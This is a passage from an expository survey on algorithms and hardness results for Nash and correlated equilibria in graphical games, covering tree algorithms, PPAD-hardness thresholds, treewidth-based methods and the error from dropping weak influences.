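| 5 | 64 | about 40,000 | 50 | about 1.8·10^10 |
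| 10 | 2,048 | about 3.1 million | 100 | about 1.1·10^22 |

The number of combinations is roughly the number of payoffs raised to the power of 4.4 when a player has two neighbours, and 6.7 when a player has ten. Because the exponent rises slowly, *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* classes the algorithm as quasi-polynomial, slower than a polynomial algorithm but much faster than an exponential one. In practice, TreeNash suits trees in which each player has two or three neighbours, but not trees in which a player has as many as ten, such as a manager with ten subordinates.

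Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, aim to remove the growing exponent by rounding the expected payoffs as well as the probabilities. An FPTAS, or fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, is an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε.

The algorithm is easiest to follow when a player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each neighbour, as Ana's is in the market game. Theorists call games with such payoffs polymatrix games. To judge a player's reply in these games, the algorithm needs only the total that each of her two actions earns. It can add the neighbours' contributions to two running totals one neighbour at a time, rounding as it goes. Many combinations of the neighbours' probabilities lead to the same pair of totals, and the algorithm keeps only one combination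 for each pair.

With ten neighbours and ε = 0.1, Ortiz and Irfan round to multiples of 1/300. If the contributions are all positive and add up to at most 1, there are about 90,000 possible pairs of totals. The neighbours' probabilities have about 10^20 combinations on a grid with 100 steps.

Rounding the probabilities uses up a third of the permitted error, and rounding the payoffs uses up the rest. For polymatrix trees with two actions, the running time is n times a fixed power of k/ε. For players with ordinary payoff tables, the algorithm averages out one neighbour at a time and rounds after each step. Ortiz and Irfan bound its running time by a constant times

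n · (2k/ε)^8 · 2^(2k),

which is polynomial in the size of the tables. The eighth power still makes this expensive for small ε, so the advance is mainly for trees with high degree.

### Exact equilibria on trees, paths and cycles

An approximate equilibrium may be far from any exact one, but Kearns and colleagues showed that TreeNash can also produce exact equilibria. This is possible because the pairs marked 1 in every exact table form a finite number of rectangles, some of which may shrink to line segments or points. In the three-player example, each of the two tables consists of three line segments.

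The reason is again that a player's gain is linear in each neighbour's probability. A player mixes only if her gain is zero. Suppose each neighbour farther from the root can use any probability in some interval. The gain is then largest and smallest when these neighbours use probabilities at the ends of their intervals, and the values of w that allow a gain of zero form at most two intervals. So each choice of one rectangle from every incoming table produces at most two new rectangles for each range of v.

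The exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case because the tables can contain so many rectangles. A leaf's table has at most three, but the numbers multiply wherever branches meet. The general bound is 3^n, or about 2·10^14 rectangles for 30 players.

Littman, Kearns and Singh, in *An Efficient Exact Algorithm for Singly Connected Graphical Games*, soon proposed a way around this. Their algorithm looks for one equilibrium instead of all of them, so it discards most of each table. For each w, it keeps a single value of v, except at a few breakpoints where v can take any value in an interval. On the three-player path, player 2's table reduces to the rule "play 1/2 whatever player 3 does", which leads directly to an equilibrium. Each player adds at most two breakpoints, so no table has more than 2n. The stated running time was of order n²·log n + n²·2^k.

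Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006) showed in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited* that the algorithm's output is not always a Nash equilibrium. One problem occurs at the breakpoints, where the algorithm jumps from one kept value of v to another and treats every value in between as available too. The neighbours' replies to an in-between value need not leave V indifferent, and if they don't, V would rather play a single action than mix. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) note in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard* that the natural repair makes the running time exponential.

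Elkind and colleagues did find a fast exact algorithm for paths. A player on a path receives only one table, so there are no branches to multiply the number of rectangles. They explain in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that the size of a table depends on the number of points at which some rectangle begins or ends. Each step along the path adds at most two such points, so the tables stay small. The algorithm computes all the equilibria of a game on a path in quadratic time. It also handles any graph of degree 2, which can only consist of paths and cycles, in polynomial time.

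Elkind and colleagues also proved that any algorithm of this kind, which passes complete tables to the root and then works back, takes exponential time on some trees, even with bounded degree and a pathwidth of 2. (Pathwidth measures how far a graph is from being a path, which has a pathwidth of 1.) This doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of a different kind. Deligkas and colleagues proved that the exact problem is PPAD-hard on trees, but their proof uses games with up to twenty actions per player, so it doesn't settle the two-action case.

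| Method | Graphs | What it finds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid version of TreeNash | Trees | An ε-equilibrium near every exact one | Polynomial for fixed degree |
| Ortiz and Irfan | Trees | One ε-equilibrium | Polynomial |
| Exact version of TreeNash | Trees | All equilibria | Exponential |
| Littman and colleagues | Trees | Sometimes not an equilibrium | Polynomial |
| Elkind and colleagues | Paths and cycles | All equilibria | Polynomial |

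### Choosing among the equilibria

A table of all the equilibria is useful when some are better than others. With some extra bookkeeping, the grid version of TreeNash can search for the approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the highest payoff for a chosen player, or the highest payoff for the worst-off player. Kearns and colleagues point out that the exact versions of these problems are NP-hard even with two players, if they have many actions.

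On trees with two actions, the exact version faces a different obstacle, which is that the best equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities. Unlike in Nash's three-player example, there is always some equilibrium in which every probability is rational. In *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Elkind and colleagues construct a path of three players, U, V and W, with whole-number payoffs. U always gets 0, so she is indifferent between her actions. If she plays action 1 with probability u, then in every equilibrium V plays action 1 with probability 1/2 and W plays it with probability (u + 1)/(u + 2). The total payoff is highest when u = √5 − 2, about 0.236.

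On longer paths, a player's probability of choosing an action in the best equilibrium can be a root of a polynomial of any chosen degree. No algorithm can write all such probabilities as fractions, so Elkind and colleagues instead compute an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best equilibrium's. On paths, their algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of the largest payoff.

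This approximation differs from an ε-Nash equilibrium in that the players have no reason to deviate, and only the total payoff falls slightly short. It may be the better choice when some players would deviate for even a tiny gain.

### Passing tables around a graph with cycles

Most networks contain cycles, so the algorithm has no root towards which to pass the tables. One solution is to merge players into groups until the groups form a tree. Each group then acts as a single player with one action for every combination of its members' actions, and the algorithm checks each member's reply separately. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, and on a large square grid every way of merging produces some large groups.

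In *Nash Propagation for Loopy Graphical Games*, Ortiz and Kearns tried passing the tables around the original graph instead. In their algorithm, NashProp, each player treats each neighbour in turn as if that neighbour were on the side of the root. Every table entry starts as 1. In each round, every player sends every neighbour a new table, which she computes from the tables she received in the previous round, using the rule from step 2 of TreeNash.

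An entry can only change from 1 to 0, so on a finite grid the tables eventually stop changing. Ortiz and Kearns also proved that the process never removes an equilibrium. If all players play their equilibrium probabilities, each player's neighbours provide a witness for her entry, so the entry stays at 1 in every round.

On a tree, the final tables lead directly to an equilibrium. On a graph with cycles, they may also allow combinations that aren't equilibria, because probabilities that are consistent along each line may be inconsistent around a cycle. NashProp therefore has a second phase, which assigns probabilities to one player and her neighbours, then extends the assignment through the graph using the tables. If no extension works for some player, it goes back and changes earlier choices. The first phase takes polynomial time for a fixed degree, but the second has no such bound.

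Ortiz and Kearns tested the algorithm on graphs with between 5 and 100 players. The graphs included single cycles, cycles with extra lines across them, square grids, and rings made up of smaller rings. Some games had random payoffs. In others, each player strongly preferred one action for most combinations of her neighbours' actions and the other action for the rest. Ortiz and Kearns ran 50 trials for each type of game and number of players.

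In the successful runs, both phases finished in fewer than a dozen rounds, even for grids with 100 players. About 3% of the 3,000 runs failed. The program never went back to change earlier choices, so some of these failures might have been avoidable.

The first phase, table-passing, was much more useful in some games than in others. In one game on a three-by-three grid, eight rounds ruled out everything except a single equilibrium. Across the main experiments, the average share of entries still at 1 when the tables settled ranged from 42% to practically 100%, depending on the type of game. Table-passing achieved the least on grids with random payoffs, because a player with several neighbours can usually find some combination of their actions that justifies whatever she does. The second phase still found an equilibrium quickly in those games, so the tables can't have been the main reason it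 succeeded there.

These results are encouraging, but the accuracy was low. For the grids and the cycles with extra lines, Ortiz and Kearns set both ε and the grid step τ to 0.2, so each player had only six possible probabilities. Tossing a fair coin already guarantees an ε of 1/2. With four neighbours and a step of 0.2, the bound dτ guarantees only an ε of 0.8, so the theory did not guarantee that the program would find a solution at 0.2.

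The total running time depends on the time each round takes as well as the number of rounds, and the time per round still grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. No player in the grids or the cycles with extra lines had more than four neighbours. The experiments also did not include games designed to be hard, which exist on graphs with cycles even when no player has more than three neighbours.

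## Where graph structure does not make equilibria easy to compute

A graphical game with 30 players and a degree of 3 has at most 480 payoffs, but finding an equilibrium can still be hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-action graphical games in which no player has more than three neighbours. If PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, as theorists believe, no algorithm can find an equilibrium in every such game in time polynomial in the number of players.

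That proof covered only exponentially small errors. Aviad Rubinstein later extended it to some constant error but didn't determine how large that error could be. In *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022), Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues found the exact errors at which the problem stops being hard.

### Players as logic gates

Hardness proofs of this kind turn another PPAD-complete problem into a game whose equilibria give solutions to that problem. When players have two actions, the natural choice is a problem about logic circuits. Suppose player v earns 1 for choosing a different action from player u and 0 for choosing the same one. Player v then plays 1 when u plays 0 and 0 when u plays 1, like a NOT gate, the circuit component that reverses its input.

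Unlike the wires in an ordinary logic circuit, players can influence one another in a loop. If three players form a ring and each wants to differ from the one before, no combination of 0s and 1s satisfies all three, because reversing an action three times gives the opposite of the original. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. A circuit that simulates a game therefore needs a third value, ⊥, for players who randomize.

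Deligkas and colleagues start from a problem of this type called Pure-Circuit. Solving it means giving every node in a circuit the value 0, 1 or ⊥ so that three types of gate all work:

- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either input is 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

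An output can take any value where these rules don't determine it. The problem would be trivial without PURIFY, because giving every node the value ⊥ would satisfy all the other gates. A solution still always exists when PURIFY is included, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

To turn the circuit into a game, we make each node a player. Playing 0 for certain stands for the value 0, playing 1 for certain stands for 1, and any mixing stands for ⊥. The easiest case to begin with is well-supported equilibria, in which a player uses an action only if its payoff is within ε of her best.

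The NOT player above already works for any ε below 1. If u plays 0 with certainty, v gets a payoff of 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 0, so she can't play action 0 at all.

For an AND gate with inputs u and v, the output player w earns 1 for playing 1 if both inputs play 1, and 1 for playing 0 otherwise. If u plays 0 for certain, w earns 1 more by playing 0 than by playing 1 whatever v does, so w must play 0.

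PURIFY takes more players. Deligkas and colleagues add d players who each earn 1 for matching u and 0 for differing. When u plays a single action for certain, all of these copiers must do the same. When u mixes evenly, they can mix in any proportions they like. The two output players, v and w, respond only to the copiers. The following payoffs make the gadget work, where a is a number slightly larger than ε and every payoff not mentioned is 0:

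- If any copier plays 1, v earns 1 for playing 1. If all of them play 0, v earns a for playing 0.
- If any copier plays 0, w earns 1 for playing 0. If all of them play 1, w earns a for playing 1.

When all the copiers play the same action with probability 1, each output player loses at least a by playing the other action. Since a is larger than ε, both output players must copy the input.

Now suppose the copiers mix. Let A be the probability that they all play 0. Player v gains (1 − A) − aA by playing 1 instead of 0, and she can mix only if this is at most ε, which requires

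A ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + a).

Similarly, w can mix only if the probability B that all the copiers play 1 is at least as large as the same fraction. The copiers choose independently, so A·B is a product of d terms of the form p(1 − p), each at most 1/4. A and B therefore can't both exceed 1/2^d. If the fraction is larger than 1/2^d, at least one of the two output players plays a single action with certainty, as PURIFY requires.

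With two copiers, ε = 0.5 and a = 0.55, the fraction is about 0.32. A and B can't both be above 0.25, so the gadget works. In general we can take a as close to ε as we like, so a suitable a exists whenever (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) > 1/2^d. Rearranging gives

ε < 1 − 2/(2^d + 1).

For every constant ε below this value, finding a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Here d, which these papers call the in-degree, is the largest number of players who affect any one player's payoff. It must be at least 2.

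Earlier proofs mostly used generalized circuits. In these, each player's probability stands for a number between 0 and 1, and the gates add, subtract and compare these numbers with a small error. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any such circuit if each gate may be off by 1/6. This limits how large an error a hardness proof based on generalized circuits can reach. Pure-Circuit avoids the limit because its gates have no numerical error.

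### Why the threshold is exact

A simple algorithm finds a well-supported equilibrium in polynomial time at ε = 1 − 2/(2^d + 1). It uses ε-dominant actions, meaning actions whose payoff is at most ε below the other action's whatever the neighbours do.

1. Look for a player with an ε-dominant action, have her play it for certain, and cross out the parts of her neighbours' tables that this rules out. Repeat until nobody else has such an action.
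2. Have everyone who is left toss a fair coin.

The players from step 1 satisfy the condition by definition. Consider a player from step 2, and suppose k of the players who affect her are also tossing coins, where k is at most d. Her payoff difference takes 2^k values between −1 and 1, one for each combination of their actions, all equally likely. Action 0 isn't ε-dominant, so at least one of these values is above ε, and action 1 isn't either, so at least one is below −ε. The sum is therefore less than (2^k − 1) − ε, and the average is less than

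1 − (1 + ε)/2^k ≤ 1 − (1 + ε)/2^d.

The right-hand side equals ε when ε = 1 − 2/(2^d + 1). The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the average is above −ε, so the expected payoffs of her two actions are within ε of each other and she may mix.

For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria, a player who tosses a coin loses only half the gap between her actions. We can therefore use a stricter test in step 1, counting an action as dominant only if it is never worse than the other by more than c. Players from step 1 lose at most c, and players from step 2 lose at most half of 1 − (1 + c)/2^d. These bounds are equal when c = (2^d − 1)/(2^(d+1) + 1).

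| Players who affect each player (d) | Well-supported ε at which the problem becomes easy | Ordinary ε from the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The thresholds in the middle column are exact, but a better algorithm might reduce the achievable errors in the last column. These errors approach 1/2 as d grows, and players can achieve 1/2 with no computation by tossing fair coins. Deligkas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant error below 1/2 at every degree unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

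The gates above don't prove this, because in an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium a player can use even a terrible action with probability ε. With ε = 0.45, an input player who should play 1 might do so only 55% of the time, so the next gate would get a very unreliable input. Replacing each player with a large group that decides by majority can make the input more reliable, as in Chen, Cheng and Tang's query bound.

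For PURIFY, one output group checks whether the share of the input group playing 1 exceeds a cut-off slightly below one half, and the other uses a cut-off slightly above one half. The share is almost always close to its mean, which can't be close to both cut-offs, so at least one output group gets a clear signal. Group size depends only on ε, so the degree stays constant, but at ε = 0.45 this simple construction needs groups of several thousand players.

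Large errors are easier to avoid when payoffs have more structure. In a polymatrix game, where a player's payoff is the sum of separate amounts from each neighbour, the threshold for well-supported equilibria is 1/3 at any sufficiently large degree. For ordinary equilibria, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of 0.191. All players start undecided, and the algorithm assumes that each undecided player will play action 1 with a probability between 0.191 and 0.809. If one action is best for a player throughout that range, the algorithm has her play it with probability 0.809. When no more players can be settled this way, the rest play each action with probability 1/2.

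A settled player loses at most 0.191, because she plays the worse action with that probability. For a player who remains, each action is best somewhere in the range, so the gap between her actions is at most 0.382, and she loses at most half of that, 0.191, by tossing a coin. The problem is known to be PPAD-complete only for errors up to 1/48, or about 0.02, so the threshold for polymatrix games lies between 0.02 and 0.191.

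### Graphs that are close to trees

Equilibria can be hard to compute even when the graph has a simple structure. Elkind and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-action graphical game is PPAD-complete on graphs with degree 3 and constant pathwidth. Later papers disagree about the value of that constant. Lampis and Lu (2026) give it as 2 in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*. For comparison, a path has pathwidth 1.

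Lampis and Lu themselves study pure equilibria. A game may have none, as the ring of three players above shows, so the task is to decide whether one exists. This is NP-complete for two-action games even with a degree of 3. But if the graph has low treewidth, we can arrange the players in small overlapping groups that form a tree, and work through the groups one by one. (The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, for the best arrangement.)

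The algorithm must store the actions of everyone in the current group and of their neighbours, so that it can check that nobody wants to switch. With two actions, degree d and treewidth t, this takes about 2^((d+1)t) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the tables. In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen published an algorithm that seemed to remove d from the exponent, leaving 2^t. Researchers accepted this as the best known result for about a decade.

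Lampis and Lu showed that the algorithm is flawed and that no other algorithm is likely to achieve its stated running time. Their proof uses the problem of choosing one member from each of k classes in a network, with N members per class, so that all the chosen members are connected to each other. Theorists conjecture that no algorithm can do this in time f(k) times a fixed power of N, for any function f, which is the conjecture that FPT differs from W[1].

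To turn the problem into a game, Lampis and Lu give each class about log₂N players, whose actions encode the number of the chosen member in binary. Their payoffs are constant, so they are indifferent between their actions. For each pair of classes, a checking player prefers action 1 exactly when the two chosen members are connected. Unless the checking player plays 1, two more players play matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the network contains one member from each class, all connected to each other.

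With five classes of 1,000 members, the game has 50 players who encode choices and 30 who check them. Every edge of the graph touches one of those 30, so the treewidth is at most 30 however many members each class has. Each checking player has 22 neighbours and a table of about 8 million payoffs, a size that is polynomial in N. An algorithm whose running time was 2^t times a polynomial in the size of the tables would therefore refute the conjecture.

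The same paper contains faster algorithms. If the groups form a path, each player's neighbours enter the calculation in some order. The algorithm needs to track only the neighbours that have already appeared or those still to come, whichever are fewer, so it tracks at most half of them except at the one point where it checks the player's reply. This reduces the exponent to ⌊d/2 + 1⌋ times the pathwidth. In a tree, three branches may meet at a group, each containing a third of a player's neighbours. The algorithm can leave out only one branch, so the exponent falls only to ⌊2d/3 + 1⌋ times the treewidth.

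For degree 3 and a width of 10, the old method takes about 2^40 steps, or a trillion. The new ones take 2^30 when the groups form a tree and 2^20, about a million, when they form a path. A third algorithm takes about 2^c steps, where c is the cutwidth. This is the largest number of lines that cross any gap between neighbours when we place the players in a row. Lampis and Lu also proved that improving the algorithms for pathwidth and cutwidth would contradict pw-SETH, a conjecture about how fast an algorithm can solve logic problems of low pathwidth.

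### Satisfying most of the players

A city planner might accept an outcome in which a few people would rather do something else. Similar relaxations don't always make a problem easier to solve. The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, shows that for many NP-complete problems, satisfying nearly all of the constraints is as hard as satisfying every one.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein's PCP-for-PPAD conjecture (2016) states that there are positive constants ε and δ for which solving a generalized circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a share δ of the gates may fail completely and the others may be off by ε. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues write in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) that the conjecture is equivalent to the same hardness claim for polymatrix games, where a share δ of the players may play arbitrarily badly and everyone else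 must be within ε of their best payoff.

The three researchers had hoped to use the conjecture to prove that two-player games are hard to solve approximately, but Rubinstein proved this another way. The conjecture remained open until an OpenAI model proved it in a preprint dated September 25, 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proof covers the stronger, original form of the conjecture, in which the translation into a circuit may increase the size of the problem only by logarithmic factors.

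So allowing a small share of dissatisfied players doesn't make the problem easy, but allowing a larger share can. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos published a polynomial-time algorithm for games in which at most two others affect each player's payoff. It satisfies about three quarters of the players when n is very large.

The algorithm sets aside some players and gives them arbitrary actions. It picks these players so that the rest fall into small clusters. Players within a cluster all affect one another, directly or through others, but no influence runs in a loop between clusters. The algorithm can therefore solve the clusters in order, starting with those that no other cluster affects. Within each cluster, it tries every combination of probabilities on a grid. Only the players set aside may be dissatisfied.

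If clusters may have up to λ players, the algorithm sets aside at most n/4 + 4n/(λ + 1) players. For ε = 0.1, the grid has 41 probabilities, so a cluster has up to 41^λ combinations. To keep the total polynomial, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos let λ grow only like log₂n. With 1,000 players, λ is 9 and the guarantee covers only 350 of them. With a million players it covers 55%, and it reaches 70% at about 6·10^23 players. The guarantee approaches three quarters only in the limit and is lower for games of realistic size, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

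A large gap remains between these two results. The problem is hard when some small share of players may be dissatisfied, but nobody has established hardness for a specific share. At in-degree two, the problem is easy for any constant share above one quarter.

Approximate equilibria are also easier to compute in two-action games than in games with many actions. Deligkas and colleagues conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could find a 1/2-Nash equilibrium in graphical games with any number of actions. Deng and colleagues showed that this is false if ETH-for-PPAD, a conjecture about the running time of PPAD problems, is true. Under the same conjecture, they also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy even 1% of the players to within 0.99 in all games with some fixed number of players and many actions.

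### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

PPAD-completeness does not determine how slow an algorithm has to be. It is compatible with a running time of 2^√n, which would make games with 1,000 players manageable. To rule out an algorithm that fast, theorists need a stronger assumption.

The usual choice for NP problems was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula made up of three-part clauses, and o(n) means any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. ETH-for-PPAD is the corresponding assumption that End-of-Line, the problem that defines PPAD, takes time 2^Ω̃(M), where M is the combined length of the two programs that compute the next and previous vertex. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller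 than M by a factor that is a power of log M.

Assuming ETH-for-PPAD, Rubinstein showed that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with N actions each takes time about N^(log N). For graphical games, the same assumption now implies a stronger bound, Golowich's conjecture that solving two-action games of degree 3 takes roughly exponential time. The conjecture follows from ETH-for-PPAD together with PCP-for-PPAD, which has now been proved. If ETH-for-PPAD holds, no algorithm for these games can be much faster than trying every combination of probabilities on a grid, which also takes exponential time.

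ETH turned out to be false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it, and a day later Anthropic published a refutation found by an internal Claude model, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That paper's algorithm also counts all the solutions to a formula, which is harder than finding one. Both proofs were checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step.

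This affects ETH-for-PPAD too, because checking a proposed answer to End-of-Line only requires running the two programs. If these programs have M logic gates in total, we can write the problem as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to M. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would then find an answer in time 2^o(M), so a version of ETH-for-PPAD that required an exponent proportional to the number of gates would be false.

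As Deng and colleagues point out, the new algorithms do not refute ETH-for-PPAD itself, because they reduce the exponent only by a polylogarithmic factor, which the tilde in the conjecture already allows for. A 3-SAT algorithm that took time 2^√n would refute ETH-for-PPAD as well. The refutation is a reason to trust the conjecture less, but it does not invalidate the lower bounds that depend on the conjecture.

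OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has no effect on how fast anyone can compute an equilibrium today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of the two algorithms in OpenAI's paper does nothing but exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Szeider also found that the statement OpenAI verified in Lean correctly expresses a subexponential bound, though a weaker one than the paper's main theorem.

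Results that depend only on PPAD-completeness, including the thresholds above, don't use ETH. The lower bounds for pure equilibria are less secure. ETH implied that FPT differs from W[1], and a stronger version of ETH implied pw-SETH, so one argument for each conjecture no longer holds. The new algorithms don't disprove either conjecture. Their running time depends on the number of variables, while pw-SETH concerns formulas whose pathwidth may be far smaller than the number of variables.

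### Correlated equilibria in polynomial time

Correlated equilibria, in which players follow a trusted outsider's recommendations, avoid most of these difficulties. A correlated equilibrium is a solution to a linear program, and the only obstacle in a large n-player game is that the program has 2^n unknown probabilities.

In *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem for trees. A player's incentive to obey her recommendation depends only on the joint probabilities of that recommendation and her neighbours' actions. The linear program therefore needs only one probability for each row of each player's small table, plus equations that make overlapping tables agree. With 30 players and a degree of 3, it has at most 480 unknowns instead of a billion. The total payoff is also a sum over these rows, so the program can find the correlated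 equilibrium with the highest total.

Probability tables that agree wherever they overlap always fit together into a single distribution for the whole game if the graph is a tree, but they may not if it has cycles. Suppose five players stand in a ring, and each player's table gives probability 1/2 to each of the patterns 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 for her and her two neighbours. The tables agree on every overlap, but no single distribution matches all of them, because five players in a ring can't alternate between 0 and 1 all the way round.

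Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm works on any graph. It relies on a fact that is easy to check for two-action games. Suppose we attach a weight a_i to player i's gain from disobeying an instruction to play 0, and a weight b_i to her gain from disobeying an instruction to play 1. Let the players choose independently with probabilities p_i, and let G_i be player i's expected gain from playing 1 instead of 0. The weighted sum of her two gains from disobeying is then

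(a_i(1 − p_i) − b_i·p_i)·G_i,

which is zero if p_i = a_i/(a_i + b_i). With weights of 1 and 3, for example, she should play action 1 a quarter of the time. So for any choice of weights, we can find independent strategies that make the weighted sum zero for every player.

The duality theorem of linear programming implies that some mixture of these independent strategies is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by disobeying. The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, a standard way of solving linear programs, to generate a sequence of sets of weights, each of which gives one list of probabilities p_1, …, p_n. After polynomially many steps, some mixture of the lists is a correlated equilibrium, and solving a small linear program with one unknown per list finds it.

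At each step, the algorithm needs only the players' expected payoffs under independent play, and in a graphical game each of these is a sum of at most 2^d terms. The outsider doesn't need a table of all 2^n outcomes either. She draws one of the lists at random, uses it to draw each player's action independently, and tells each player the action drawn for that player.

This method gives no control over which correlated equilibrium it finds, and finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard on general graphs. To see why, take any network and create one player for each point and one for each line. The players for the points always earn 0. A player for a line earns 1 if the players at its two ends choose different actions, and 0 otherwise. No player's action affects her own payoff, so nobody gains by deviating and every distribution over the players' actions is a correlated equilibrium.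 The highest total payoff is therefore the largest number of lines that can run between two groups when we split the points in two. Computing this number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, even though at most two other players affect any player's payoff.

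## The error from leaving weak influences out of the graph

In many groups, everyone affects everyone else a little. Most of the customers a shop loses go to rivals on the same street, but a few go to every other shop in the city. An exact graphical game would therefore link every pair of shops, and its payoff tables would be as large as the original ones. A modeller can keep the strong links and leave out the weak ones. The equilibria of this reduced game are approximate equilibria of the true game, and the error depends on how much influence the modeller leaves out.

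### How large the error can be

Let δ_ij be the most that player i's payoff can change when player j alone switches actions. For each player i, the modeller chooses which other players to keep in i's table. She fixes the dropped players at reference actions, such as action 0, and copies the matching entries from the true table. Let Δ_i be the sum of δ_ij over the dropped players.

1. Take any combination of actions and move the dropped players to their reference actions one at a time. Each move changes i's payoff by at most δ_ij, so her true and reduced payoffs differ by at most Δ_i.
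2. Expected payoffs are averages over combinations, so the same limit applies to mixed strategies.
3. At an equilibrium of the reduced game, i gains nothing there by deviating. In the true game, her current strategy may earn up to Δ_i less than in the reduced game, and the alternative may earn up to Δ_i more. She can therefore gain at most 2Δ_i.

An equilibrium of the reduced game is thus an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game with

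ε ≤ 2 · max_i Δ_i.

If an algorithm finds only an approximate equilibrium of the reduced game, its error adds to this one.

The factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose both of i's actions earn 0.5 in the reduced game and she plays action 1. A dropped player who leaves his reference action may lower i's payoff from action 1 by δ and raise her payoff from action 0 by δ, so she could gain 2δ by switching.

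The modeller can halve the bound by averaging payoffs over the dropped players' actions, as if each player tossed a fair coin. Each coin matches the player's actual action half the time, so the expected difference between the true and reduced payoffs is at most Δ_i/2. But computing this average exactly requires the full table.

By the same argument, every equilibrium of the true game is a 2·max_i Δ_i-Nash equilibrium of the reduced game. A search that finds all of these approximate equilibria will therefore find every true equilibrium.

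How much an error matters depends on the range of the player's payoffs. A loss of 0.01 is minor if the payoffs range from 0 to 1, but it is half the range if they run from 0.50 to 0.52. Ortiz and Irfan therefore recommend rescaling each player's payoffs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which doesn't change the equilibria.

### Influence that fades with distance

Suppose the players stand on a long line, and a player at distance r can change another's payoff by at most 0.2·2^(−r). If we keep everyone up to distance R on both sides, the dropped influences add up to at most

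2 · 0.2 · (2^(−(R+1)) + 2^(−(R+2)) + …) = 0.4 · 2^(−R),

so ε is at most 0.8·2^(−R). Keeping neighbours up to distance 3 gives ε ≤ 0.1 with 2^7 = 128 entries per player. Going out to distance 6 gives ε ≤ 0.0125 with 2^13 = 8,192 entries. Each extra step halves the error and quadruples the table, and the length of the line doesn't matter.

The savings depend on how quickly influence fades. The table below compares this line with one where influence falls as 0.2/r², and with a group of 100 players who each influence everyone else by 1/100.

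| Influence | Entries per player for ε ≤ 0.1 | Entries per player for ε ≤ 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2·2^(−r) at distance r | 128 | 8,192 |
| 0.2/r² at distance r | 131,072 | about 7·10^38 |
| 1/100 from everyone | about 4·10^28 | about 1.3·10^30 |

The number of distant players matters too. On a tree where everyone has three neighbours, there are 3 players at distance 1, 6 at distance 2, 12 at distance 3 and so on. If influence halves with each step, as on the first line, the players at each distance together contribute 0.3 to the sum. Cutting the graph at any fixed distance then leaves out a large total influence.

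Even when the tables are small, finding a mixed equilibrium can take a long time. On the first line with R = 3, a program can work along the players in order, but checking one player's reply requires the probabilities of seven players. If we allow another 0.1 of error for rounding, each probability has 61 possible values, which makes about 3·10^12 combinations per player. With R = 6 and the same rounding error, there are about 10^27 combinations per player. Reducing the truncation error may therefore make the game too slow to solve. Checking for pure equilibria is much faster, with 128 combinations per player at R = 3, but the game may not have a pure equilibrium.

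### Influence spread evenly

If each of n players has an influence of 1/n on every other player, and the modeller keeps d neighbours per player, the bound is 2(n − 1 − d)/n. For small d and large n, this is close to 2, which makes the bound useless because no player can gain more than 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The reduced game can also be as bad as the bound allows. Suppose 101 players each want to be in the minority, and a player's payoff is the share of the other 100 who choose the opposite action. The modeller keeps ten neighbours for each player and fixes the other 90 at action 0. In the reduced game, action 1 earns at least 0.9 and action 0 at most 0.1, so everyone chooses action 1. If everyone does this in the true game, they all get 0, and any one player could get 1 by switching alone.

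Leaving out links therefore works only when a few players account for nearly all the influence on each player. When many small influences add up to a large one, the modeller needs to track their total. *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (2013) finds approximate equilibria using a single summary of everyone's actions, and the error depends on how much one player can change that summary.

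### A small payoff error far from equilibrium

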